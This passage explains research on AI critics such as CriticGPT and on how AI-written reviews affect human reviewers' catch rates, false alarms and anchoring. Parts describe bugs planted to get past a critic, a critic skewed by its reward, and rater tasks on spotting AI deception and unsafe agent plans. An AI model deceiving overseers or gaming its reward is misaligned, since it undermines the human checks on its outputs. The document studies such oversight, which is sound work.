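The software then chooses among all 28 critiques, including the short ones from the first round. It picks the one with the highest value of

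reward model's score + length modifier × number of quotations.

The length modifier is a number that the researchers set. In this invented example, three of the 28 critiques are in contention:

| Critique | Quotations | Reward model's score | Total with modifier 0 | Total with modifier 0.3 | Total with modifier 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.9 | **1.9** | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| B | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | **2.7** | 3.5 |
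| C | 5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 | **3.6** |

Critique A wins when the modifier is below 0.2, B wins between 0.2 and 0.4, and C wins above 0.4. Critique C has one more quotation than B, but its reward score is 0.4 lower, perhaps because the additional comment looks doubtful. A modifier of 0.5 makes up for the lower score, but 0.3 does not.

The modifier adds the same amount for a false alarm as for a real bug, so only the reward model's score counts against bad comments. A higher modifier therefore tends to raise both the catch rate and the number of false alarms and nitpicks. Because the modifier is used only in the final choice, the researchers could generate the 28 critiques once and see which one each setting would select.

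The researchers tried four settings, which gave CriticGPT's critiques an average of two, three, four or five quotations. Unless the paper states otherwise, its results for "CriticGPT" come from the setting with an average of four. The researchers also ran the search with ChatGPT writing the critiques and the same reward model scoring them. ChatGPT's critiques improved, but the search offered a narrower range of trade-offs between thoroughness and accuracy than it did with CriticGPT, so the critic's own training still mattered.

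McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training future models. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of human ratings for each setting and train a model on each set, which was too expensive.

OpenAI's later code reviewer offers a similar choice through written instructions. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a written account with the same title as the talk, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that developers can ask for only the most critical and certain problems or for as many findings as possible. They credit CriticGPT with shaping their methods but describe it as a system for simpler tasks that was not suitable for practical use.

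## What CriticGPT and the people using it found

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on two collections of bugs. The planted bugs came from programs that contractors had tampered with and that the researchers kept out of training. The detected bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, found when a rater doing ordinary work on ChatGPT's training data gave a program a low score and described a clear problem with it. These flaws were accidental, but the collection included only ones that somebody had already noticed. On average, they were less severe than the planted bugs and easier for people to find.

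The tests also differed in who wrote the critique. In some, CriticGPT worked alone, and in others a contractor edited its critique. The combinations of bug type and critique author are easy to confuse. For example, one sentence of the paper's abstract gives a preference rate from the detected bugs and then a finding about catch rates from the planted ones.

Contractors saw a description of the known bug and compared four critiques of the program at a time, as in CriticGPT's training. In these tests, they did not know who or what had written each critique, and they never rated their own.

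### CriticGPT alone on planted bugs

The people in this comparison came from the pool of contractors that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks. They declined 4%, mostly because the text was not in English or the task was broken.

CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than these contractors did, and contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. Ordinary ChatGPT, which wasn't specially trained as a critic, also caught many more bugs than the contractors, so only part of CriticGPT's advantage over them came from its special training.

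The choice of bugs does not obviously explain this result. The contractors who planted them had tried to get them past a critic, which should have made them harder for models in particular. The choice of people matters more. McAleese and colleagues thought some people could surely beat the models, but they wanted a representative sample of the contractors who produced OpenAI's training data. The result shows that CriticGPT was better than those contractors, but it does not show that CriticGPT was better than an expert reviewer.

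The researchers read the human critiques to find out why people did so badly, and gave three reasons, starting with the most important:

1. Contractors made fewer comments when they had no help from a model.
2. They sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for example of a particular Python library.
3. Some of the planted bugs were simply hard to spot.

The contractors may have stopped looking after finding a problem or two. If so, paying them to write longer reviews might have closed part of the gap, but the researchers did not test this. Lack of reading time probably explains much of the 2022 result with summaries, but it is a poor explanation here because 50 minutes is plenty of time to read a few dozen lines of code.

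The researchers tested whether a larger model could match CriticGPT without the special training. They trained models of several sizes and measured each by its pre-training compute, the computing power used in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Larger models missed fewer planted bugs. Extending the trend for ordinary ChatGPT suggested that it would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match CriticGPT.

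The estimate that CriticGPT's training was worth a 30-fold increase in scale is a rough extrapolation. It applies only to planted bugs, and to CriticGPT without the search procedure that lengthened its critiques. On detected bugs, that version could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT. The researchers attributed this to its caution and to the smaller amount of computing power used to train it. They also found that it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs, so the training was worth much less on other kinds of bug.

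### Contractors with a pre-filled critique

The researchers tested people and CriticGPT together by putting CriticGPT's critique into the contractor's answer before the contractor started work. The contractor could then keep, edit or delete each comment and add new ones. A contractor who did nothing therefore accepted the critique, whereas raters in the 2022 experiment had to click on a critique to adopt it.

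Contractors often kept comments unchanged, and they also often deleted them. They less often edited the wording or added comments of their own.

The results for these teams come from the detected bugs. Teams wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They raised fewer false alarms and nitpicks than CriticGPT, but more than unassisted contractors. One would expect this from people who mostly delete comments, because deleting can remove a false alarm but can't reveal a bug that CriticGPT missed.

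To assess whether a critique was comprehensive, another contractor judged whether it had missed any clear and severe problem. That contractor had a description of the detected bug but might not have noticed others. Comprehensiveness is therefore not quite the same as a high catch rate, and the team results are not directly comparable with the higher catch rate on planted flaws in the 2022 experiment.

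An example from the paper shows how hard it can be to decide which comments to delete. A participant in an earlier security study had written a program to encrypt and decrypt messages. One of CriticGPT's comments was that the program discarded the authentication tag, a short code that lets the recipient check that nobody has altered the message. Another was that it imported an encryption library as `Crypto` instead of the "preferred" name, `Cryptodome`. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments is a false alarm.

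The objection about the tag describes a real weakness. The objection about the name is just as specific but wrong, since `Crypto` is the library's normal name and `Cryptodome` belongs to a separate version of the package. A contractor who did not know the library would have to look this up before deleting the comment. OpenAI acknowledged that false comments sometimes led its raters to make mistakes.

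Jain and colleagues cite CriticGPT as a case in which the human-AI team could not outperform the AI alone. This is true of comprehensiveness, but it leaves out that the team raised fewer false alarms.

More recent critics are much stronger, but people still find some bugs that they miss. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 real bugs from open-source projects. The best AI reviewer found 71.9% of them in its five highest-ranked comments. The researchers built the collection so that human reviewers had found half of the bugs before the projects accepted the code. Adding the bugs that only the best AI reviewer found would bring the total to 82.1%.

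That total holds only if people still find what they would have found alone, and assistance can prevent this. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 raters on questions about factual accuracy, unsafe plans and deception. On the questions the AI got wrong, groups of three unassisted raters were right about 36% of the time. Groups who saw the AI's suggested answers, or its partly completed work, were right only 21% or 22% of the time. Neither kind of help was a critique, but a pre-filled critique also gives people the AI's conclusion before they have formed their own.

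The form of the help may matter. When Jain and colleagues showed raters only the search results and quotations that their AI fact-checker had gathered, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on the sentences the fact-checker had judged correctly and did not fall on the rest. This benefit disappeared in a later round, when the raters had more practice. In that round, showing them the fact-checker's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate than raters without help.

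### What the preference rates mean

A preference rate is the share of comparisons in which contractors rated one critique above another, counting ties as half. A rate of 50% means no overall preference.

| Comparison | Bugs | Preference rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT over an unassisted contractor | Planted | More than 80% | – |
| CriticGPT over an unassisted contractor | Detected | 62.8% | 58–67% |
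| Contractor with CriticGPT over an unassisted contractor | Detected | 60.4% | 56–65% |
| CriticGPT over ChatGPT | Detected | 62.7% | 57–69% |

The paper reports 69% intervals, which extend about one standard error either side of the estimate. The table widens them to the more usual 95%.

OpenAI announced that people with CriticGPT outperform those without it "60% of the time". This refers to the 60.4% in the table, which is how often another contractor would prefer a team's critique to an unassisted contractor's. It does not measure how much better the team's critique was, but heise online's article *CriticGPT* reported that people using it performed 60 percent better.

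The 63% figure is also confusing because it refers to two different comparisons. In the paper's abstract, it is how often contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones, while in OpenAI's announcement it is how often they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's. Both are correct because the two rates happened to be almost equal.

CriticGPT's advantage over people was much smaller on detected bugs than on planted ones. It won four comparisons for each one it lost on planted bugs (a preference rate of 80%), but only about 1.7 on detected bugs (62.8%). Contractors probably did better on detected bugs because a person had already found every one of them. CriticGPT may also have done worse on them because its training had concentrated on planted bugs. The preference rates alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

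In the table, CriticGPT also did 2.4 percentage points better alone than with a contractor, but this difference is about the size of the standard error on each rate and could easily be chance. The teams' failure to do clearly better is more surprising, because contractors judging the critiques had instructions to favour accuracy and mark down nitpicks, and the teams' critiques contained fewer false alarms and nitpicks than CriticGPT's. Perhaps the judges gave these faults little weight or missed some of them.

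### Thoroughness against false alarms

Throughout the project, McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug. Models that raised more false alarms also tended to catch more bugs, both planted ones and ones people had already detected. A longer list of problems is more likely to include both the real one and a false one.

Part of this effect arises because the researchers counted critiques with at least one false alarm, not individual false comments. Suppose that each comment has a 15% chance of being false, independently of the others. A critique with two comments then has a 28% chance of containing a false alarm, and a critique with five has a 56% chance. Unassisted contractors made fewer comments than the models, which may partly explain their low rate of false alarms.

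The researchers could make CriticGPT more or less thorough by changing the length setting in its search procedure. On detected bugs, settings that made its critiques more comprehensive also produced more false alarms and nitpicks. At a given rate of false alarms and nitpicks, the teams wrote more comprehensive critiques than CriticGPT could alone.

The teams did better than the curve, which is the strongest evidence in the paper that the contractors improved the critiques. The researchers could have made critiques shorter just by changing the setting, and a contractor who deleted comments at random would have removed comments about real bugs along with false ones. The contractors must therefore have had some ability to tell which comments were wrong.

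How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what they cost. Trębacz and colleagues, describing OpenAI's later code reviewer, give a formula for the expected value of showing a comment to a developer:

P(correct) × S − V − P(incorrect) × F,

where S is the cost that a correct comment saves, V is the cost of checking the comment and F is the damage from a false alarm. Suppose that a correct comment saves an hour, checking takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20 minutes. The comment is worth showing if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being correct. If checking cost nothing, the threshold would fall to 25%.

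Trębacz and colleagues recommend different designs for different uses. A tool whose comments developers read should avoid false alarms even if it misses some bugs, because people stop using a tool that wastes their time. An automatic check used in training a model can be allowed to flag too much. CriticGPT's intended use had features of both. Raters had to spend time on its comments, and accepting a false one could lower the score of a good answer in ChatGPT's training data. McAleese and colleagues described the rate of false alarms and nitpicks as still quite high, even with the improvements from training and search.

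### Errors in "flawless" answers

The researchers also looked for accidental flaws that nobody had reported. They took a large set of answers from ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called "flawless". CriticGPT then wrote one critique of each answer, without the search procedure. Most of the answers did not involve code, although CriticGPT had learned to critique only code. If CriticGPT raised a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with access to the critique.

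In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check, a second rater who reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique marked them down by a similar amount only 6% of the time.

The 24% covers only the answers in which CriticGPT raised a problem, so it does not mean that critiques revealed four times as many bad answers. If CriticGPT raised problems in half of all the "flawless" answers, the reviewers would have marked down 12% of the full set. If it raised problems in a fifth of them, the reviewers would have marked down less than 5%, which is below the rate for a second rater without critiques.

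The figures do show that critiques could make better use of reviewers' time. A reviewer who checked only the answers that CriticGPT had criticised would find a substantial problem in about one in four, compared with one in 17 for a second rater without critiques. McAleese and colleagues improved on this by prioritising the answers whose critiques the reward model scored highest. Reviewers were then more likely to find a problem and saw fewer false alarms.

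Three things could have contributed to the difference between 24% and 6%. CriticGPT may have picked out answers that were worse than average, it may have helped reviewers see problems they would have missed, and it may have led them to mark down answers that were fine. Nobody had planted these flaws, so there was no reference description to check the reviewers' decisions against. Having other people review the answers CriticGPT had criticised, without seeing the critiques, would have shown how much of the difference came from its choice of answers.

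Even so, the audit found hundreds of apparent errors that a rater had passed as flawless.

### Whether critiques lead to a better model

McAleese and colleagues did not test whether CriticGPT's critiques would lead to a better model. That would have meant training one model on judgements raters made with critiques and another on judgements made without them, which was too expensive. They assumed instead that if contractors caught more bugs, the resulting data would produce a better model. OpenAI was already starting to bring similar critics into its rating process when it announced CriticGPT in June 2024.

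The researchers said the assumption could fail because a critic may remove some human biases but introduce new ones. Data with fewer errors overall could then still teach the model a worse habit. If unassisted raters overlook bugs more or less at random, their mistakes add noise but don't consistently reward any particular kind of bad code. But if every rater uses the same critic and it always flags a harmless way of handling files, the model will learn to avoid that method. If the critic always misses a certain kind of security hole and raters come to rely on it, the model can learn that code with that hole gets top ratings.

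A rater who finds more problems may still choose the worse of two answers. When the researchers measured such choices on difficult programming-contest problems, critiques did not significantly improve them.

Later work has tested part of the missing step. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) trained a critic to predict whether a proposed idea would improve a machine-learning method, then used its verdicts as the reward for training a model that proposes ideas. The model received +1 if a majority of the critic's verdicts predicted an improvement and −1 otherwise, and no experiments checked the verdicts during training. The model generally got better with more training on both tasks in this test, designing clustering algorithms and generating graphs, with a clearer trend on graph generation. This shows that a critic's judgements can improve a model, but because the critic supplied the reward directly,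 the experiment does not show what happens when people read critiques and decide which ones to believe.

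## Independent tests of people working from an AI review

OpenAI tested its AI critics with its own contractors. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues tested professional developers, and those who started from a GPT-4 review found no more of the planted flaws than those who started without one.

### Twenty-nine developers and 48 planted issues

The 29 participants had a median of ten years' programming experience. Twenty-eight were working developers, and the other was a graduate student who had previously worked as a developer. They reviewed six small programs, such as a maze generator, a stopwatch and a to-do list. Each program had a Java and a Python version, and the 12 versions ranged from 75 to 528 lines.

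The researchers planted 48 issues, between one and seven in each version. They wanted a realistic mix, and an earlier study had found that about three-quarters of the issues reviewers report concern how easy code is to maintain, not whether it works. Based on the paper's percentages, about 34 of the 48 were maintenance issues, such as an unnecessary nested condition that duplicated some code. The other 14 were functional bugs, such as a number converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers. The researchers avoided obvious faults such as crashes.

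They asked each developer for three reviews, one under each of these conditions:

- **No help.** The developer reviewed the program alone.
- **GPT-4 review.** The developer started from a review by ChatGPT Plus, which the researchers had simply asked for a detailed review of the program.
- **Perfect review.** The developer started from a list of every planted issue. The researchers wrote it, had ChatGPT reword it and told participants that it was automatic. It stood in for a future AI reviewer that misses nothing important.

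In the two assisted conditions, the comments were already attached to the relevant lines in the developer's code editor. The developer could delete or rewrite them and add others. A developer who did nothing submitted the comments unchanged, as with CriticGPT's pre-filled critiques.

Because some developers did not finish all three reviews, the researchers analysed 72 reviews, 24 from each condition, chosen so that each program appeared equally often in every condition.

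### Longer reviews with the same catch rate

| | No help | GPT-4 review | Perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues in the review provided | – | 42% (average) | 100% |
| Planted issues in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Issues of any kind in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines that the 24 reviews commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
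| Minutes spent (median) | 37 | 42 | 50 |
| Reviewer's confidence, from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers with a GPT-4 review reported about 50% more issues than developers without help, but the additional issues were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated the issues from 1 (optional to fix) to 3 (serious enough to block the code). The average rating was 2.2 for the planted issues, 1.8 for the other issues that unaided developers found, and 1.6 for the other issues that GPT-4 raised. For example, GPT-4 suggested adding comments to a method that was already fairly clear, but missed the base-8 bug.

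Neither kind of AI review saved time; the assisted reviews took somewhat longer, although the differences could be due to chance. Developers with the perfect review spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, while those without help spent 12 minutes writing them. Even a correct comment takes time to understand and check against the code.

*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a similar slowdown on real code in a randomised trial at Meta. Reviewers wrote their own comments, and an AI system then proposed a patch for each one. Total review time rose by 3%, which could also be due to chance, and reviews took longer when more patches were visible. The reviewers felt responsible for checking the patches as well as the original code, so the team hid the patches unless a reviewer chose to open them.

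Extra time doesn't necessarily mean closer reading. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners reviewing code with planted faults. An "AI-generated" label made them look at complex code for up to 60% longer, but their eye movements suggested that they read it no more thoroughly. The researchers did not give participants an AI review or score how many faults they found.

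In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, developers kept an average of 89% of the issues in GPT-4's reviews and nearly all of those in the perfect reviews. This shows that they were willing to accept an AI system's comments, but it is weak evidence that they could tell correct comments from false ones. The perfect reviews contained no false comments to reject, and the experiment did not measure how many of GPT-4's comments were false.

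### What an AI review adds and what it takes away

An AI review that contains 42% of the planted flaws can show a person flaws they would have missed. But a person who spends time checking the AI system's comments may search less, and so miss flaws they would have found alone.

Suppose a program has 100 planted flaws and the AI review lists 42 of them. A person working alone finds half of the listed flaws and half of the others. The person with the AI review keeps all 42 and ends with 50, as the typical developer did.

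| | Flaws found alone | Flaws found with the AI review |
|---|---|---|
| The 42 flaws in the AI review | 21 | 42 |
| The 58 other flaws | 29 | 8 |
| Total | 50 | 50 |

The AI review adds 21 flaws to the person's total and also takes away 21. If the person had searched as hard as before, they would have finished with 42 + 29 = 71 flaws.

This calculation is only an illustration, because it combines an average (42%) with a median (50%) and assumes that the flaws the AI system found were no easier for people to find than the rest. If the person could have found all 42 alone, plus 8 others, the totals would be the same even if they had searched just as hard with the review. The two catch rates therefore don't prove that the AI review discouraged searching.

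The number of issues developers added themselves is better evidence. Developers given GPT-4's reviews submitted an average of 11.8 issues, including 7.1 kept from the reviews, so they added about 4.7 of their own, compared with 7.7 for developers working alone. Some of this drop is harmless because GPT-4 had already listed issues that the developers would otherwise have reported themselves.

Reviewers who started from an AI review each commented on about as many lines as unaided reviewers did, but they tended to choose the same lines as each other. In the Java number converter, three unaided reviewers reported eight issues in places that neither of the other two had mentioned, while three reviewers with GPT-4's comments reported three such issues. Teams add a second or third reviewer to notice different things, and they get less of that benefit if all the reviewers start from the same AI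 review.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer or number one sees. Not every comment has this effect on a code reviewer. In an earlier experiment by Spadini and colleagues, described in *First Come First Served* (2022), 85 people reviewed code, some with a comment about a bug already visible. The researchers expected the comment to make reviewers overlook other types of bug, but it did not. Unlike a single comment, a full review with nine points can look as if somebody has already searched the whole program.

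Anchoring makes people miss fewer flaws when the AI review is better. If the review listed 90 of the 100 flaws, a person who stopped searching would still finish with 90, and would lose at most the few they would have found among the other ten. Recent AI reviewers are much stronger than GPT-4 was, so anchoring probably lowers the total number of flaws found by less now. But it still makes a person less likely to notice a flaw that the AI missed, and with a strong critic, finding those flaws is most of what a person can contribute.

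### Why OpenAI's results looked better

In OpenAI's 2022 experiment, people caught 45% of misleading summaries when they had AI-written critiques, up from 27% without them. Contractors who used CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than those who didn't. Tufano and colleagues found no such benefit, and several differences between the studies could explain why.

Tufano and colleagues used a general-purpose model with a one-sentence request, while OpenAI had trained its critics to find flaws. This can't fully explain the different results, because ordinary ChatGPT also caught many more planted bugs than OpenAI's contractors did. The kind of flaw probably matters too. OpenAI's contractors planted bugs in programs of a few dozen lines. Most of the issues Tufano and colleagues planted left the program working, and some of their programs were ten times as long. There are many reasonable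 ways to tidy up a 500-line program, so a critic can make nine sensible suggestions without mentioning the planted issue. The experiment included only 14 functional bugs, too few to show whether GPT-4's reviews helped people find them.

The people in the 2022 experiment also had more room to improve, because they were skimming unfamiliar passages. The developers in Tufano and colleagues' study spent an average of 42 minutes on a program when working alone and found half of the planted issues.

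OpenAI had other contractors judge the critiques written with CriticGPT, while Tufano and colleagues counted how many planted issues reviewers found. The assisted reviews in the Tufano study caught no more of these issues than the unassisted ones, but they were longer and raised more points, so they might have won a comparison like OpenAI's.

Finally, the experiment was small, as the researchers acknowledged. They estimated that GPT-4's reviews had almost no effect on the odds of finding a planted issue, but the 95% interval runs from half the odds to double. For a developer who finds 50% of the issues alone, that means finding between about 33% and 66% with a review. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because their statistical model treats every issue as a separate observation, even though one developer might review seven in the same program. In the 2022 experiment, critiques multiplied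 the odds of finding the flaw by about 2.2. Tufano and colleagues' data are consistent with a smaller benefit, but an effect that large would be surprising.

### When the AI system's advice is wrong

Three connected studies from 2025 and 2026 looked at how people use an AI system's advice when it is right and when it is wrong. Raters answered questions or gave verdicts, which the researchers checked against an answer key. The studies did not ask raters to list flaws in a piece of work.

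Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study is the closest to a test of critiques. The sentences that raters checked came from Gemini's ordinary answers, so any errors were accidental rather than planted. The researchers split the raters into ten groups and gave each group a different part of the AI fact-checker's output, or nothing. A verdict with reasoning, the format most like a critique, helped raters when the fact-checker was right and misled them when it was wrong. A verdict without reasoning or a confidence score did not significantly mislead them. Showing one group a full argument for each verdict kept raters from being misled, but also removed the benefit they got when the fact-checker was right.

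The researchers had more success when they divided the sentences between the fact-checker and human raters. Across all 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time. On the 280 where its confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' verdicts for those 280 sentences and the fact-checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When the raters could also see the evidence the fact-checker had found, but not its verdict, accuracy reached 91.3%.

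Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried a similar approach with more than 420 participants and 1,886 questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. On a set of questions where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had low confidence, participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%.

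Most of that gain came from accepting correct suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. People tended to favour the first suggestion over the second, even when the second was correct. Dividing all the questions between people and the model according to confidence raised accuracy by only 0.4 points over the model alone, so the larger benefit in Jain and colleagues' study did not recur.

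The researchers also tried breaking each question into smaller ones and giving people the ones the model was unsure about. This helped with some factual and reading questions but not with detecting deception. In one kind of failure, the model broke a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, none of them about whether the AI system in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. A person who follows an AI system's plan for checking something can miss a problem that the plan leaves out.

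In October 2026, Shi and colleagues adapted both methods to try to correct these faults. They showed raters up to three candidate answers in random order, with the model's confidence hidden, and had the model explain how each smaller question related to the main one. The overall effects were small. Groups of three raters were right 62.5% of the time without help, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with the smaller questions.

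These averages combine large changes in opposite directions. Accuracy fell by about 15 points where the model was wrong. Where the model was right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with candidate answers and 11.5 with the smaller questions. In a task where raters judged whether an AI agent's plan was safe, unaided groups recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% for groups with the two kinds of help.

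Hiding the ranking did not solve the problem. In a test of spotting lies by AI models, the answer the model ranked first was sometimes wrong while another answer on the list was right. In those cases, only 11% of the raters who chose an answer from the list chose the right one, which is worse than picking at random. Position and confidence scores can't explain this, because the raters could not see which answer the model ranked first. The wrong answer, or the explanation beside it, probably convinced people for some of the same reasons that the model ranked it first.

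These figures don't prove that the help caused the losses. Shi and colleagues collected the data for each condition in separate studies and had no record of assigning people at random. Only 11 people judged the plans unaided. The comparison also classes each question by the answer the model gave separately in a benchmark test, which was not always the advice raters saw.

Two of the eight sets of questions involved deliberate deception by an AI model, but the mistakes in the assistant's advice were accidental. The three studies therefore show how well people resist such mistakes, but not how often they catch planted flaws.

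### Reviewing first and reading the AI review afterwards

Tufano and colleagues recommend that developers write their own review before they see the AI system's. In the example with 100 flaws, the person would find 50 alone and then add 21 more from the AI review, for a total of 71. This would not save time, as the researchers point out, but it might catch more flaws. Shi and colleagues also suggest asking for a person's judgement before showing advice.

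Some evidence supports changing the order. In an experiment on product ratings, *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI-written summaries influenced people more when shown before customers' reviews than after them. The customers' reviews had about the same influence in either position. The participants were forming opinions of products, though, not looking for errors.

Bad advice can still mislead people who have already committed to an answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four difficult two-choice questions each, on medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants recorded their answer and their confidence in it, then questioned GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and could change their answer. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right for exactly three of each person's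 four, but participants knew only that it was usually right.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by always accepting the model's answer. In the 192 cases where that answer was wrong, participants ended with the right one only 72 times. The half who had first read an AI model's arguments for both answers did better than the rest when the model was wrong, but not significantly better overall. In a second study, people checked long answers from GPT-4 by searching the web, and their confidence in the answers grew even when the answers were wrong.

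Experts also move towards an AI system's answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared pathology experts' independent estimates of the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images with the estimates they gave after seeing an AI system's figure. In their final estimates, the experts gave the AI system's figure almost as much weight as their own. This happened whether the figure would improve their estimate or make it worse, and the effect appeared stronger under time pressure.

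However, a developer who has already reported a bug can add the AI system's comments to the list without deleting anything, whereas a person giving a single answer or estimate has to give up the right one to accept a wrong one. The remedy should therefore work better for code review than Recchia and colleagues' results suggest. The greater risk may be that developers put less effort into their own review because they know another will follow.

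*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with more than 20,000 reviews for ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. Some reviewers received automated feedback on reviews they had already written, and 27% of them revised their reviews. Judges who did not know which reviews had received feedback found the revised ones more informative. These results do not show that the feedback helped reviewers find more errors in the papers.

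Kim and colleagues' own trial, at the ICML conference in 2026, compared a ban on language models with a policy that let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish text, but not to find weaknesses. It therefore did not test critiques. The policy made almost no difference to papers' scores or reviewers' confidence. The comparison was imperfect, because 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban who answered a later survey said they had used a language model anyway.

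In a survey of developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% often worried that overreliance on AI would make reviews shallower. Most reported some active checking, and 56% said they dismissed or flagged inaccurate AI comments.

*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned, more direct test of Tufano and colleagues' remedy, in which 50 students from one laboratory will review research. Each student will complete and lock a review. Some will then receive AI feedback, while the others continue without help for the same length of time. The equal time matters because a second look can reveal new flaws even without AI, and the remedy is worth adopting only if the AI feedback adds more than a second look alone.

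## How planted flaws differ from accidental ones

In the tests by McAleese and colleagues, the planted bugs were more severe on average than the detected ones, which were ChatGPT's own mistakes. The planted bugs were also harder for people to find. Contractors working without help wrote comprehensive critiques less often when the bug was planted.

The detected bugs are a poor sample of accidental bugs because they include only those that people notice. Comparing planted bugs with them therefore doesn't show that planted bugs are the stricter test, or that a critic that catches planted bugs will easily catch accidental ones.

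### Errors that nobody noticed

Suppose ChatGPT makes 100 bugs, half easy to find and half hard, and a rater notices 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. A second rater with the same abilities then looks for the same bugs.

| Group of bugs | Easy | Hard | Share the second rater notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accidental bugs | 50 | 50 | 45% |
| Detected by the first rater | 40 | 5 | 72% |
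| Missed by the first rater | 10 | 45 | 23% |

If raters noticed 40% of a set of planted bugs, the set would look hard compared with the accidental bugs that a first rater detected. But it would be only slightly harder than accidental bugs as a whole, and much easier than the accidental bugs the first rater missed, which are the ones raters most need a critic to help them find.

Automatic tests can find accidental bugs that people would overlook. In an experiment on hard programming-contest problems, McAleese and colleagues had ChatGPT write many solutions, then paired solutions that passed such tests with solutions that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct program in each pair and could not run the code. Comments from an early AI critic did not significantly help them, because the critic could not spot the bugs. The researchers suspected that the critic was at a disadvantage,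 since ChatGPT had made many attempts at each problem while the critic wrote only one critique of each solution.

This result shows that some accidental bugs are very hard to find, which nobody could learn from the collection of detected bugs. It doesn't show that accidental bugs are usually harder to find than planted ones, because contest problems are harder than most requests people send to ChatGPT.

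The planted bugs are also a biased sample, because a contractor has to think of each one, edit the program to introduce it and explain it in writing. Real bugs can involve many distant lines and be hard to explain, and McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs like that. They called the difference between planted bugs and a model's natural errors a key limitation of their work.

The choice of bugs also affected what CriticGPT learned. For most of the project, the researchers judged their critics mainly by the catch rate on planted bugs. Reinforcement learning improved that rate more than it improved critiques of detected bugs. The critic left out types of error that were rare among the planted bugs, probably because of the reward. A comment about such an error would rarely match the reference description, and a contractor might mark it down as a nitpick.

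Some of the improvement carried over to detected bugs, where CriticGPT beat a similarly trained version of ChatGPT. The search procedure generally helped with both planted and detected bugs. It is unclear how much of the improvement carried over, because the researchers measured the catch rate for planted bugs but comprehensiveness for detected ones.

### Small automatic changes to programs

Software engineers have dealt with this problem for longer. Many test their methods on mutants, which are copies of a program with one small, automatically generated change, such as a plus sign turned into a minus or a deleted statement. A set of tests catches a mutant if at least one test gives a different result on the altered program. The mutation score is the share of mutants the tests catch, and engineers often treat a high score as a sign that the tests would also catch real faults.

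In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) studied this question using 357 real faults from five Java programs and 230,000 mutants. For each fault, they compared two sets of tests that differed only by the test that exposed it. If the set with that test also caught more mutants, someone who wrote tests to catch those mutants might well have caught the real fault.

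This happened for 73% of the faults. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger kinds of automatic change. The remaining 17% had no counterpart among the mutants. These included faults such as a badly chosen algorithm, which no small edit imitates. Test suites that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults.

In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) objected that this correlation came largely from the number of tests. A set of 1,000 tests will usually catch more mutants and more real faults than a set of 10, even if mutants and real faults have little in common. When they compared test sets of the same size on Java and C programs, the correlation was weak. Fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults, so the rest mostly added noise to the score.

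However, they also found that the test sets with the highest mutation scores caught significantly more real faults than random sets of the same size. Artificial faults can therefore be a good guide for improving tests even when the score poorly predicts how many real faults the tests will catch.

Longer critiques are more likely to catch a given bug, so a critic that beats another on both planted and accidental flaws may do so simply because it writes more comments. A fairer comparison would hold the number of comments fixed, or at least the number of false alarms.

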